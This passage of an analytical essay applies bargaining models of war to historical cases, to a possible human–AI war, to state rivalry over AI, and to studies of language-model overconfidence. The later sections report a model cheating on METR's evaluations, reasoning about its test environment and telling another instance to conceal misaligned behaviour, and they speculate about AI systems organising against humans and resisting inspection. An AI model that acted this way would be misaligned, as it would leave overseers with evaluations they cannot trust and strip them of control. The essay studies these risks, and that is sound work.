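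The same figures show why Japan would keep the plan secret. If each side loses 0.1 by going to war, Japan expects 0.40 from a surprise attack, while Russia, confident of winning, will concede no more than 0.15. If Japan reveals the plan and Russia believes it, both put Japan's chance of winning at 0.35. Any share for Japan between 0.25 and 0.45 is then better for both than war. But if they settle in the middle, Japan gets only 0.35, less than the 0.40 it expected from a surprise attack. An even split of the good would have been better for both than the war Japan was planning, but Japan had no safe way to show Russia this.

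Japan could have shown the quality of its troops without revealing its plan, for instance by letting Russian officers watch them train. Fearon replies that the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own forces, but this applies more to announcements than to demonstrations. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that the Japanese army may have had a policy of keeping its strength secret.

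Hidden information may not fully explain Japan's attack. Russia was finishing its railway to the Pacific and could expect to have more troops in Manchuria every year. If Japanese leaders thought their odds were fifty-fifty now and worse later, they had a reason to attack even if Russia had agreed with all their estimates. This is a commitment problem, and the chief of staff's insistence on an immediate attack is as consistent with it as with a wish for surprise.

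### When both sides know the same facts

Fearon considers it entirely plausible that military analysts in different countries would reach different conclusions about the same weapons and tactics, because war is complicated. He leaves this out of his theory, which assumes a common prior.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped that assumption to model "underlying differences in how actors think the world works". In their model, the two sides bargain during a war that follows a random walk, with each battle moving the front one step towards victory for one side or the other. The sides can start with different beliefs about the fighting even when neither has hidden information.

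In a random walk, a small disagreement about battles can become a large one about the war. Let b be A's chance of winning each battle, and suppose the war ends when one side has won m more battles than the other. A's odds of winning the war are then

p = b^m / (b^m + (1 − b)^m).

This is the ratio formula again, with m as the exponent. If A thinks it will win 55% of battles and B thinks A will win 45%, their estimates for the next battle differ by only 0.10. But if victory takes a lead of five battles, A estimates its chance of winning the war at 0.73 and B estimates it at 0.27. That gap of 0.46 would prevent a settlement unless war cost the two sides together nearly half the value of the good.

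In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), the economist Muhamet Yildiz models two sides that openly disagree about their bargaining power. Each is optimistic about how often it will get to make the next offer. Yildiz proved that if this optimism will last long enough, the two sides agree at once. Each knows that the other will be just as demanding tomorrow, so the right to make tomorrow's offer is worth too little to wait for.

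His *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) considers two sides that learn as they go. Each expects events to prove it right and persuade the other, so both hold out. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7 and B thinks A's chance is 0.3. Both expect a trial of strength next month to show who is right, after which they will divide the good according to A's true chance. If each loses 0.1 by waiting, A will accept no less than 0.6 today and B will concede no more than 0.4, so they wait. Without the trial, neither would expect waiting to persuade the other.

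In Yildiz's models, neither side can take the good by force. Between states, which can use force, a lasting disagreement that leads to a deal in his models could lead to war instead. His work on learning applies more easily to war. For example, peace talks may be especially likely to stall when both armies expect to do well in a spring offensive.

### The defence of the common prior

Fey and Ramsay (2005) replied in *The Common Priors Assumption* that Smith and Stam had given up the common prior for no good reason. Smith and Stam had pointed to countries that watch the same events and draw different conclusions about their chances. Fey and Ramsay showed that two rational countries with a common prior can do this if each also has private information.

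In one example, A and B observe a war between other countries in which one side uses a new weapon. At first, six situations are equally likely. A would beat B in two of them, and the outcome of the foreign war rules out two others. Each country can use its advisers and military history to rule out more. Situation 2 is the true one.

| Situation | Winner if A and B fight | Consistent with the foreign war | Possible as far as A knows | Possible as far as B knows |
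|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | B | No | No | No |
| 4 | B | No | No | No |
| 5 | B | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thinks the truth is either 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B thinks it could also be 5, so it puts A's chance at 1/3. They disagree even though both learned the same thing from the foreign war. Now suppose both find out that situation 6 is false. A becomes certain that it would win, while B raises its estimate of A's chance only to 1/2. The gap between their estimates grows from 0.17 to 0.50. If each side loses 0.1 from fighting whoever wins, or 0.2 in total, they could have settled before the discovery but not after it.

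In another example, both countries initially put A's chance of winning at 1/3. A shared discovery then leaves A's estimate unchanged but raises B's to 1/2. Their beliefs diverge here too, but this divergence makes peace easier because B now rates A's chances higher than A does.

The disagreement in the table would end if A and B talked honestly. A would have known from its private information who was going to win in situations 1, 3, 4 and 5. So if A says before the discovery that its chance of winning is 1/2, B can work out that the true situation is 2 or 6, and will move its own estimate to 1/2 as well. Fey and Ramsay accept that their no-war theorem still applies to countries with a common prior.

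Fey and Ramsay argue that blaming war on differing priors explains very little, and compare it to saying that nations fight because they like to. They also ask what differing priors could be if they do not come from education, culture or experience. All three are information, so people who differ because of them could have started from a common prior.

This is a fair demand for an explanation, but it does not show that differences between people always work like differences in information. Someone who shares a prior with an opponent would treat the opponent's honest estimate as evidence and move towards it, even without hearing the reasons. Real officials may instead discount it because they think the opponent was badly taught. Fey and Ramsay can call the teaching private information, but if neither side gives weight to what the other has learned, the disagreement will last as it does in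 Smith and Stam's model.

### What disclosure should do

If hidden information prevents two sides from reaching a settlement, verified disclosure should let them reach one. Disclosure should help much less if they agree about what forces each side has but disagree about how forces produce victory.

Disclosure could even prevent a settlement. Two sides that disagree about k in the ratio formula can still settle while both believe that their armies are equally strong. If an inspection reveals that A's army is twice as strong as B's, and A believes in the higher k, their estimates diverge and a settlement may become impossible. They need evidence about k, such as a joint study of past battles, but they may disagree about which battles are relevant.

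The mock lawsuits come close to a test, since both parties had read the same case file and still disagreed. But self-serving bias caused much of that disagreement, and a disagreement over military doctrine without that bias might be easier or harder to resolve.

### How battles bring estimates together

Battles provide evidence that neither side controls, and both sides usually see who won. Suppose A begins as confident as if it had seen itself win seven out of ten battles against B, while B begins as if it had seen A win three out of ten. Each adds the results of real battles to this imaginary record. After n real battles, of which A has won w, A puts its chance of winning another at (7 + w)/(10 + n), and B puts A's chance at (3 + w)/(10 + n). For simplicity, let the chance of winning the war equal the chance of winning a battle, and suppose A wins 40% of the battles.

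| Battles fought | Won by A | A's estimate | B's estimate of A's odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

After n battles the gap is 4/(10 + n), whoever won them. If each side would lose another 0.1 by continuing the war, they can first settle after ten battles, with A receiving 0.45 of the good. If A had won eight of those battles instead of four, they could have settled at the same point, but A would have received 0.65. In this example the results of the battles affect only the terms of the settlement, because its timing depends on how many battles are fought. More battles would be needed if the sides sometimes disagreed about who had won.

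Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, reached a similar conclusion for rational sides with a common prior. His two states take turns making offers. Whenever one refuses, they fight a battle, which brings one of them a step closer to total victory. If both know the chance of winning each battle, they agree on the first offer and never fight. War occurs because only one side knows this chance.

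The uninformed side learns both from battles and from how its opponent bargains. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and wins 40% of battles against a strong B and 60% against a weak one. Losing one battle raises A's estimate that B is strong from 0.50 to 0.60. Three more losses in a row raise it to 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. Suppose also that a strong B always refuses A's offer and a weak B refuses it one time in five. A single refusal before any fighting raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.83, about as much as four lost battles. If A wins the next two battles, the estimate falls to 0.69.

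These numbers are only an illustration, but offers and refusals also reveal more than fighting does in Slantchev's equilibrium. Bargaining is easier to manipulate than a battle, and he explains how a state should combine the evidence from both when it conflicts. He suggests that states may have good reason to delay open negotiations until after an armistice, because a willingness to talk can reveal so much.

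According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting loses its purpose once the two sides' expectations are close enough. They can make peace if they agree that one side has a 0.6 chance of eventual victory, even if they don't agree that it will win. For the same reason, a state can start a war without expecting to win it. If a strong state slightly overestimates its weaker opponent, the weaker state may gain by fighting briefly and then settling.

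The peace of 1905 fits this account fairly well. Japan had won the major battles on land and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, but it was running out of money, and Russia could still send more troops to Manchuria. The two governments settled at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, before either army had collapsed. Russia gave up its position in southern Manchuria and half of the island of Sakhalin but paid no indemnity. It made peace partly because of what it had learned by fighting and partly because a revolution had broken out at home that January.

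Smith and Stam predict from their model that two states are less likely to fight over a later dispute if their previous war was long. If they do fight again, the new war is likely to be shorter when the previous one was long and destructive. Both predictions follow if the sides remember what they learned from the earlier war. In the table, the gap after 30 battles is half as large as after ten, so the sides could settle a later dispute even if fighting had become less destructive. But a long war also exhausts countries and may leave the loser unable to fight, so finding this pattern would not show that learning caused it.

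### Evidence from secret alliances and naval battles

Researchers who want to test whether disagreement causes war seldom know what each side believed. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub instead used secret alliances, which give a state reason to expect more help in a war than its opponent allows for. Suppose two states look evenly matched, and a secret ally would raise either state's chance of winning to 0.65. If one state has such an ally, the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.15. If both do, the total is 1.30, which is too high for a settlement if each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely where secret alliances gave states grounds for conflicting estimates.

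Secret alliances are better evidence than a comparison of armies, because one side knows about the alliance and the other does not. But states do not sign them at random. In April 1866 Italy secretly promised to join Prussia in a war against Austria, on condition that Prussia started it within three months. War broke out in June. Prussia was already preparing to fight when it signed, so the alliance was partly a result of the coming war. Prussia would also lose Italy's promised help if it waited past the deadline, and a state whose advantage will soon expire has a reason to attack even if its opponent knows everything. An association between secret alliances and war could therefore reflect commitment problems as well as disagreement about the odds.

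David Lindsey's *Mutual Optimism and Costly Conflict* (2018) studies naval battles in the age of sail. Captains could count an enemy ship's guns through a telescope but could not see how well its crew handled them. In June 1813 the British frigate *Shannon* and the American frigate *Chesapeake* met off Boston with similar numbers of guns, and both captains were willing to fight. *Shannon* captured *Chesapeake* in about 15 minutes. The British captain had drilled his gunners for years, while the American captain had taken command only weeks before.

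An expected long-term shift in power is rarely why two ships fight after meeting by chance. But commitment problems can arise within a single day, as when a captain sees enemy reinforcements on the horizon and has a reason to attack before they arrive. Captains also fought for reasons unrelated to their odds of winning. In 1757 the Royal Navy executed Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost against a French fleet, and officers who remembered this might engage an enemy they did not expect to beat.

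Two captains also have much less to bargain over than two governments. Evidence that captains fought when both were optimistic would support the idea that optimism leads to battle, but it would do less to explain why states fail to agree on how to divide a territory.

Disclosure is one way to separate these explanations. When a secret alliance becomes public, the opponent can correct its estimate, but the alliance still changes the balance of power. If the danger of war then falls, hidden information was probably part of the cause. Germany and Austria-Hungary published their secret alliance of 1879 in February 1888, during a period of tension with Russia, and no war followed. But they published it as a warning, so Russia learned of the treaty and their determination at the same time.

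## Conflicts involving advanced AI

Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and they would differ from each other far more than any two states do. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that there is a significant chance of such a war if AI systems come to rival states in power. His argument about misjudged odds has five steps:

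1. Future AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals, and enough power to make a war with humanity a real contest.
2. War would destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would prefer some settlement if they agreed on the odds of victory.
3. The odds would be unusually hard to estimate.
4. Humans and AI systems would reach different estimates, and would not merely be unsure.
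5. If their estimates differ enough, no settlement satisfies both sides, and they go to war.

Goldstein also thinks commitment problems could cause war, mainly because AI systems are likely to keep getting stronger, which gives humans a reason to attack early. This argument doesn't require the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning.

### The AI systems in question

Goldstein writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers across much of the economy. He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with human goals, that they can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and that they have roughly human-level power, including the ability to carry out cyber, drone, and chemical or biological attacks.

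He expects conflicting goals because developers can't write a goal directly into a system. Instead, they reward certain behaviour during training, and the system may learn a goal that fits the rewards but isn't what they wanted. More power and resources would help the system achieve whatever goal it learned, so it would compete with people for them.

### When war destroys part of the prize

In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, each side pays a fixed cost to fight. Goldstein instead assumes that war destroys a share d of the disputed good and that the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability p, A expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

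A will accept any share x of at least p(1 − d). B will accept a settlement if its own share, 1 − x, is at least (1 − p)(1 − d). The settlement range is therefore

p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d),

and its width is d. In the example it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein's preprint gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects to get from war, not the most that B would let A have. With even odds, his formula would reduce the range to a single point.

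If the two sides disagree, A demands at least p_A(1 − d), and B will concede no more than 1 − (1 − p_B)(1 − d). No settlement satisfies both when

p_A − p_B > d/(1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of the good (d = 0.2), the gap must exceed 0.25 to rule out a settlement. With fixed costs that add up to 0.2, it would only have to exceed 0.2. The limit is higher when war destroys part of the good because only the winner bears the destruction, so a side that is more confident of winning also expects to lose more to it. If war would destroy half the good, the limit is 1, and no disagreement about the odds can rule out a settlement. Even if both sides were certain of victory, each would expect only 0.5 from fighting, which an even split would give it without a war.

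### Why the odds would be hard to estimate

Three of Goldstein's seven reasons concern what AI systems can do. Developers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but there is no obvious way to convert a score into a chance of winning a war. It is also hard to predict how a system will approach a task, because its methods emerge from training and no programmer wrote them. A system that behaves predictably in tests may also use surprising strategies in a new environment.

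His other four reasons concern the war itself. The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet instead of territory, and there is little record of such conflicts. Some weapons might work against only one side, since a chemical that kills people may do nothing to a computer. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, whereas rival states have often fought over the same territory. Finally, AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much that speed would help.

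These reasons overlap. If there had been even one such war, people would know something about how the two sides fight, which weapons work and how much speed matters. Some parts of the war would also be fairly easy to judge, because AI systems need electricity, data centres and replacement chips, and both sides could see how much of these humans controlled.

### An attempt to measure one model

Problems with benchmarks are already visible. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

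GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's result depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
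|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

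The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of tests. Which one is most useful depends on the purpose. A company that wants reliable software would count cheating as failure, but a general who wants to know how dangerous the model would be as an opponent might count it as success, because attackers in cyberwarfare also find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Analysts who agree about everything the model did could therefore still disagree about how strong it is.

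Better tests could probably narrow the spread. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. But even an exact time horizon would not give the odds in a war. Exploiting a badly protected test is also probably much easier than breaking into a military network.

### Why the two sides would disagree

Two sides that know equally little can still agree that the odds are even and settle. Goldstein recognises this objection and gives three reasons why humans and AI systems would also disagree about the odds.

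One is that they may analyse the same data in different ways. But different methods don't always produce the kind of disagreement that prevents a settlement. If the two sides' errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, both sides overrate themselves only a quarter of the time, as in the example of the border clash.

Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be agents with their own aims, and may keep thinking of them as obedient tools after that has stopped being true. People who did so would, in effect, put their own chance of winning a conflict at 100%.

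Suppose these people face an AI system that puts its own chance of winning at 0.3, and that war would destroy 0.2 of the good. The humans demand at least 0.80. The AI system demands at least 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, which leaves the humans at most 0.76. No settlement satisfies both, because the gap between the two estimates is 0.30, which is over the limit of 0.25. If the humans had a little doubt and put their chance at 0.9 instead of 1, they would accept 0.72, and the two sides could settle on any human share between 0.72 and 0.76.

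Certainty could also prevent a settlement even when there are terms that both sides would prefer to fighting. If the AI system gave itself only a 0.2 chance of winning, it would accept a 0.16 share of what is in dispute, and humans could keep as much as 0.84. But people who think they are dealing with a tool are unlikely to make it an offer.

There is good evidence that people are often overconfident, though most of it comes from surveys and experiments. It is less clear that they would remain certain of beating AI systems as those systems grew stronger. Goldstein himself cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Political leaders may worry less than researchers do, but they would have seen much more of what AI systems can do by the time those systems could rival states.

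His remaining reason is that both sides have a motive to bluff, and bluffs may have more effect when people have little idea what AI systems can do. In Slantchev and Tarar's single-offer game, the side making the offer rationally accepts a greater risk of war when the other side's possible strength varies more widely. Suppose humans make the offer to an AI system, and fighting would cost the two sides 0.2 in total. If humans think the AI system's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.4, a low offer is worth the risk only if they think the probability of the higher figure is at most a third. If the two possibilities are 0.1 and 0.6, a low offer is worth the risk as long as that probability is at most 0.71.

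Bluffing about strength can cause a war even when neither side is overconfident. But this requires the AI system to know its own strength better than humans do, because otherwise it would have no private information to bluff about.

### Whether AI systems would bargain

The model also assumes that each side can make a decision and keep to it. Goldstein describes how AI systems could organise themselves to do this. They might begin by striking at companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all and vote online on shared decisions. They could set up a police force to protect themselves from hostile humans and other AI systems, and once it was strong enough to resist a small state, they could use it to collect taxes. He adds that AI systems could fight without a government of their own, as guerrillas do in civil wars.

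There are early signs that a model may try to enlist copies of itself. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want. Such attempts involve far less coordination than a common government would provide. A loose group can also fight more easily than it can settle, because no member can promise that the others will keep a deal.

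Uncertainty about which AI systems would join the war could by itself make the two sides disagree about who would win, much as uncertainty about Britain did in 1914. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI side would win with probability 0.6 if most AI systems joined it, and 0.1 if most stayed loyal to humans. If the AI side's leaders think there is an 80% chance that most would join, they put their chance of winning at 0.50. If humans think there is only a 20% chance, they put the AI side's chance of winning at 0.20. This gap of 0.30 would rule out a settlement if war would destroy 0.2 of the good.

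Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks the model does not apply to far stronger systems, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the difference in power grows. Suppose an AI system would beat humanity 99% of the time, in a war that would destroy only 0.001 of what they were disputing. A settlement could give humans between 0.010 and 0.011. If humans thought their chance of winning was 1.2% instead of 1%, they would demand more than 0.011, and there would be no settlement.

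Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, might follow soon after AGI because AI systems can help build their successors. Humans would then fear that AI was about to become the stronger side, and AI systems would expect humans to try to shut them down. Both sides might have reason to strike first, even if they would rather cooperate.

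### Reducing disagreement about the odds

Goldstein proposes several ways to bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Researchers could develop better benchmarks, particularly for abilities that matter in war, and invest more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Others could run wargames involving AI. Developers could also try to make AI systems analyse data much as people do.

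Better benchmarks would help most if AI systems knew their own strength and humans did not, because an accurate test would then reveal the private information that was preventing agreement. However, a system may realise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A system preparing for a conflict could hide its strength to avoid alarming people, or exaggerate it to get better terms. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. An accurate test might also reveal that AI systems were quickly getting stronger, which would give humans a reason to attack while they could still win.

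Interpretability could reveal an AI system's plans as well as its abilities. If the system's chance of winning depended on surprise, as Japan's partly did in 1904, exposing the plan would lower that chance as well as correct the human estimate of it, so the system would have a reason to resist inspection. Wargames don't require inspecting the system, and they might show leaders ways of losing that they had not considered. But their designers have to make assumptions about what AI systems can do, which is the main thing they don't know.

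Making AI systems reason like people could backfire, since people who read the same case file often reach different conclusions, each favouring their own side. Rendall and colleagues quote James Johnson's warning that AI trained partly on human data will carry the biases of states and designers into weapons. The proposal also conflicts with another of Goldstein's ideas, to build AI systems that think so differently from one another that they struggle to act together. If they all reasoned like people, they might cooperate more easily. And if they were too different to cooperate, they would also struggle to keep a peace agreement.

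Some of Goldstein's other proposals would make disagreement less dangerous without reducing it. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, they could trade with people, and both sides would lose the benefits of that trade if they went to war. If this loss raised the share of the good that war would destroy from 0.2 to 0.3, the largest disagreement that still allowed a settlement would rise from 0.25 to 0.43. Goldstein also suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and letting AI systems take part in democratic government.

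Goldstein would consider giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. States have often limited their wars by respecting borders or sparing civilians, but AI systems may have no borders or civilians of their own, so he worries that a war with them would become total. A territory would give both sides a recognisable line to stop at.

But limits on war could also make it easier to start one. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. With even odds, a limited war destroys 0.2 of the good and a total war destroys 0.8. If both sides expected total war, no disagreement about the odds could rule out a settlement. If they expected limited war, a gap of more than 0.25 between their estimates of the odds would rule one out.

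### Rivalry between states over AI

States could also fight each other over AI without any AI system being a party to the conflict. A government can photograph a rival's data centres from space, but the photographs do not show which algorithms are running there or how capable the resulting systems are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, Brundage says states can make informed estimates of one another's computing power. But a country may run a data centre on another's territory, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

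Suppose A and B agree that A has twice as much computing power, but each believes its own algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as the other's. A thinks it has a 3-to-1 advantage in effective computing power, while B thinks A's advantage is only 1.33 to 1. If military strength were proportional to effective computing power and k were 2 in the ratio formula, A would put its chance of winning at 0.90 and B would put A's chance at 0.64. The gap of 0.26 is just enough to rule out a settlement if war would destroy 0.2 of the good.

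A lead in AI may also take a long time to become a military advantage. Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, production processes and thousands of decisions before an army can use it. Two governments that agree about whose AI is better could therefore still disagree about whose army is stronger.

Rendall and colleagues argue that states are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. They think two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect. Suppose B thinks the odds are even, but A has broken into B's military networks and knows that it would win with probability 0.8. If war would destroy 0.2 of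 the good, A demands at least 0.64 and B will concede no more than 0.60. A can't prove its advantage without giving B the chance to repair its networks.

Fearon thinks cyberwarfare could instead make peace slightly more likely. A government that can't rule out intruders in its own systems will be less confident about carrying out complex operations. If both sides lowered their estimates of their own chances of winning for this reason, they would find it easier to settle. But this works only if both suspect their own systems are vulnerable, and a successful intruder will try to prevent that suspicion.

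He also doubts that AI will allow one nuclear power to conquer another. To do so, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the opponent's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. With 1,000 independent steps, the strike would succeed about 90% of the time if each step worked 99.99% of the time, but only about 37% of the time if each worked 99.9% of the time. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real test data.

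Nuclear weapons should make misjudgements about AI less dangerous, as long as both states expect a war to be ruinous. But one side might believe that AI had given it a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

Suppose A thinks AI would let it disarm B. It puts its chance of winning at 0.95 and expects war to destroy only 0.05 of the disputed good, so it will accept no less than 0.90. B thinks the odds are even and expects war to destroy 0.9 of the good, so it would concede up to 0.95 to avoid war. Both would therefore prefer a settlement giving A between 0.90 and 0.95 to war. But B assumes that A expects war to be as destructive as B does and would settle for 0.05, so B may offer far too little.

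Fear of a rival's future strength could also lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on its rivals. Its opponent may attack first because it doesn't know whether the rising state would use this power to violate its sovereignty. The rising state therefore tries to show that it would hold back, whereas a state in Fearon's signalling models tries to show that it would fight if challenged. The two states could go to war even if they agreed exactly on the odds of winning, because the hidden information is about the rising state's intentions.

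Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such a war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's AI programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, so each would be reluctant to attack the other's data centres. The danger would be greater if one country's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and make better use of it.

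States could reduce some of this uncertainty by being more open. Kreps argues that uncertainty about AI, more than its power, leads to miscalculation. She thinks rapid development could be safer than slow if rivals could follow each other's progress through published evaluations and signs of how much computing power each was using. But METR could not produce a robust estimate even with access to GPT-5.6 Sol and a record of its reasoning. A foreign government with only the published results would have more room to interpret them in its own favour.

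Openness can also make a race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) warns that competitors who know too much about each other's progress may skimp on safety, which raises the risk of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. Two states that shared all their information might agree on their odds of winning and have less reason to fight, but the one that was behind would know how far it had to go to catch up and might skimp on safety to do it.

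## How AI systems judge their own chances

If an AI system took part in a dispute, or advised a government in one, its estimate of the odds of winning would affect whether the two sides could settle. Researchers can test these estimates more easily than those of political leaders, because they can run the same contest many times and record what each side expects. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and comes from debates and coding tasks.

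### Debates between language models

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) describes 60 debates among ten language models on six policy questions. In each debate, two models wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then wrote rebuttals and closing speeches after seeing the earlier rounds. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

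The AI debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance at the end.

These figures show overconfidence even though Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the debaters' estimates of their own chances must average 50% if they are calibrated. The AI judges often disagreed with one another, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, but this does not explain the result, because the average is still 50% if one side has a 70% chance and the other 30%.

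In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. This can happen in a single debate between calibrated sides if they have different information, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling it logically impossible. But it happened too often for the debaters to be calibrated. Only one side can win a debate, so at least 37 of these claims were wrong. The other 23 debates can have added at most one such claim each, for a total of at most 97. At least 38% of the claims were therefore wrong, while calibrated debaters would be wrong in no more than about 25%.

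In three further sets of debates, models argued against identical copies of themselves.

| Opponent | Average after opening | Average after closing | Both sides at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with each side's estimates visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

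A model debating its own copy should win about half the time, yet the average estimate was well above 50% unless the instructions gave 50% as the right answer. Even then, the average rose during the debate. OpenAI's o3-mini always began at exactly 50% when given that figure, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 36% on average.

### What a debate leaves out

If two sides in a dispute were as confident as the debaters in the first row were at the end, their estimates of their own chances of winning would add up to 1.67, and they could settle only if their combined costs of fighting came to at least two-thirds of the value of the disputed good. But the debaters lost nothing by arguing and had no option to settle, so a model that had to choose between a deal and a costly fight might judge its chances differently.

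Prasad and Nguyen also asked the models to think of their estimates as bets in dollars. This makes the numbers harder to interpret, because the right stake depends on the payoffs as well as the chance of winning. But the models seem to have treated their estimates as probabilities, since their bets averaged 50% when the instructions gave their chance as 50%.

Arguing for one side may raise confidence. Prasad and Nguyen report that college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average, although their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that three models changed their stated confidence when asked to answer as an expert or a layman, while their accuracy stayed the same. Playing a general in a wargame might likewise make a model more confident.

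Considering the other side helped the models, as it had helped the business students who listed the weaknesses in their own case. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why their opponent could win, confidence rose by only about 3 percentage points during the debate, instead of 10 or 11, but it still ended at 70%.

### Predicting success at tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve.

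The second experiment is closer to a choice between fighting and settling. It offered each model nine work contracts, one at a time. A successful job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, but the model could decline a contract for no gain or loss. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each task. A model that put its chance at 70% would expect to make $0.40 per contract, although accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

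The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so they chose badly mainly because the estimates were too high. An overconfident model might reject a good settlement for the same reason. Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the time, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests that it was risk-averse. In a dispute, risk aversion would widen the settlement range and offset some of the overconfidence.

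*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared people with four chatbots on trivia, predictions of football games and Academy Awards, and a drawing game. Both groups overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots became, if anything, more confident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

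If AI systems judged battles this way, fighting might not narrow the gap between two sides' estimates. In the earlier example of learning by fighting, the gap narrows because each side counts its defeats. But Gemini had to judge its own answers, whereas a side in a war usually finds out when it has lost a battle.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that many newer models, but not all, are still overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then had a second instance of the same model estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct.

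| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

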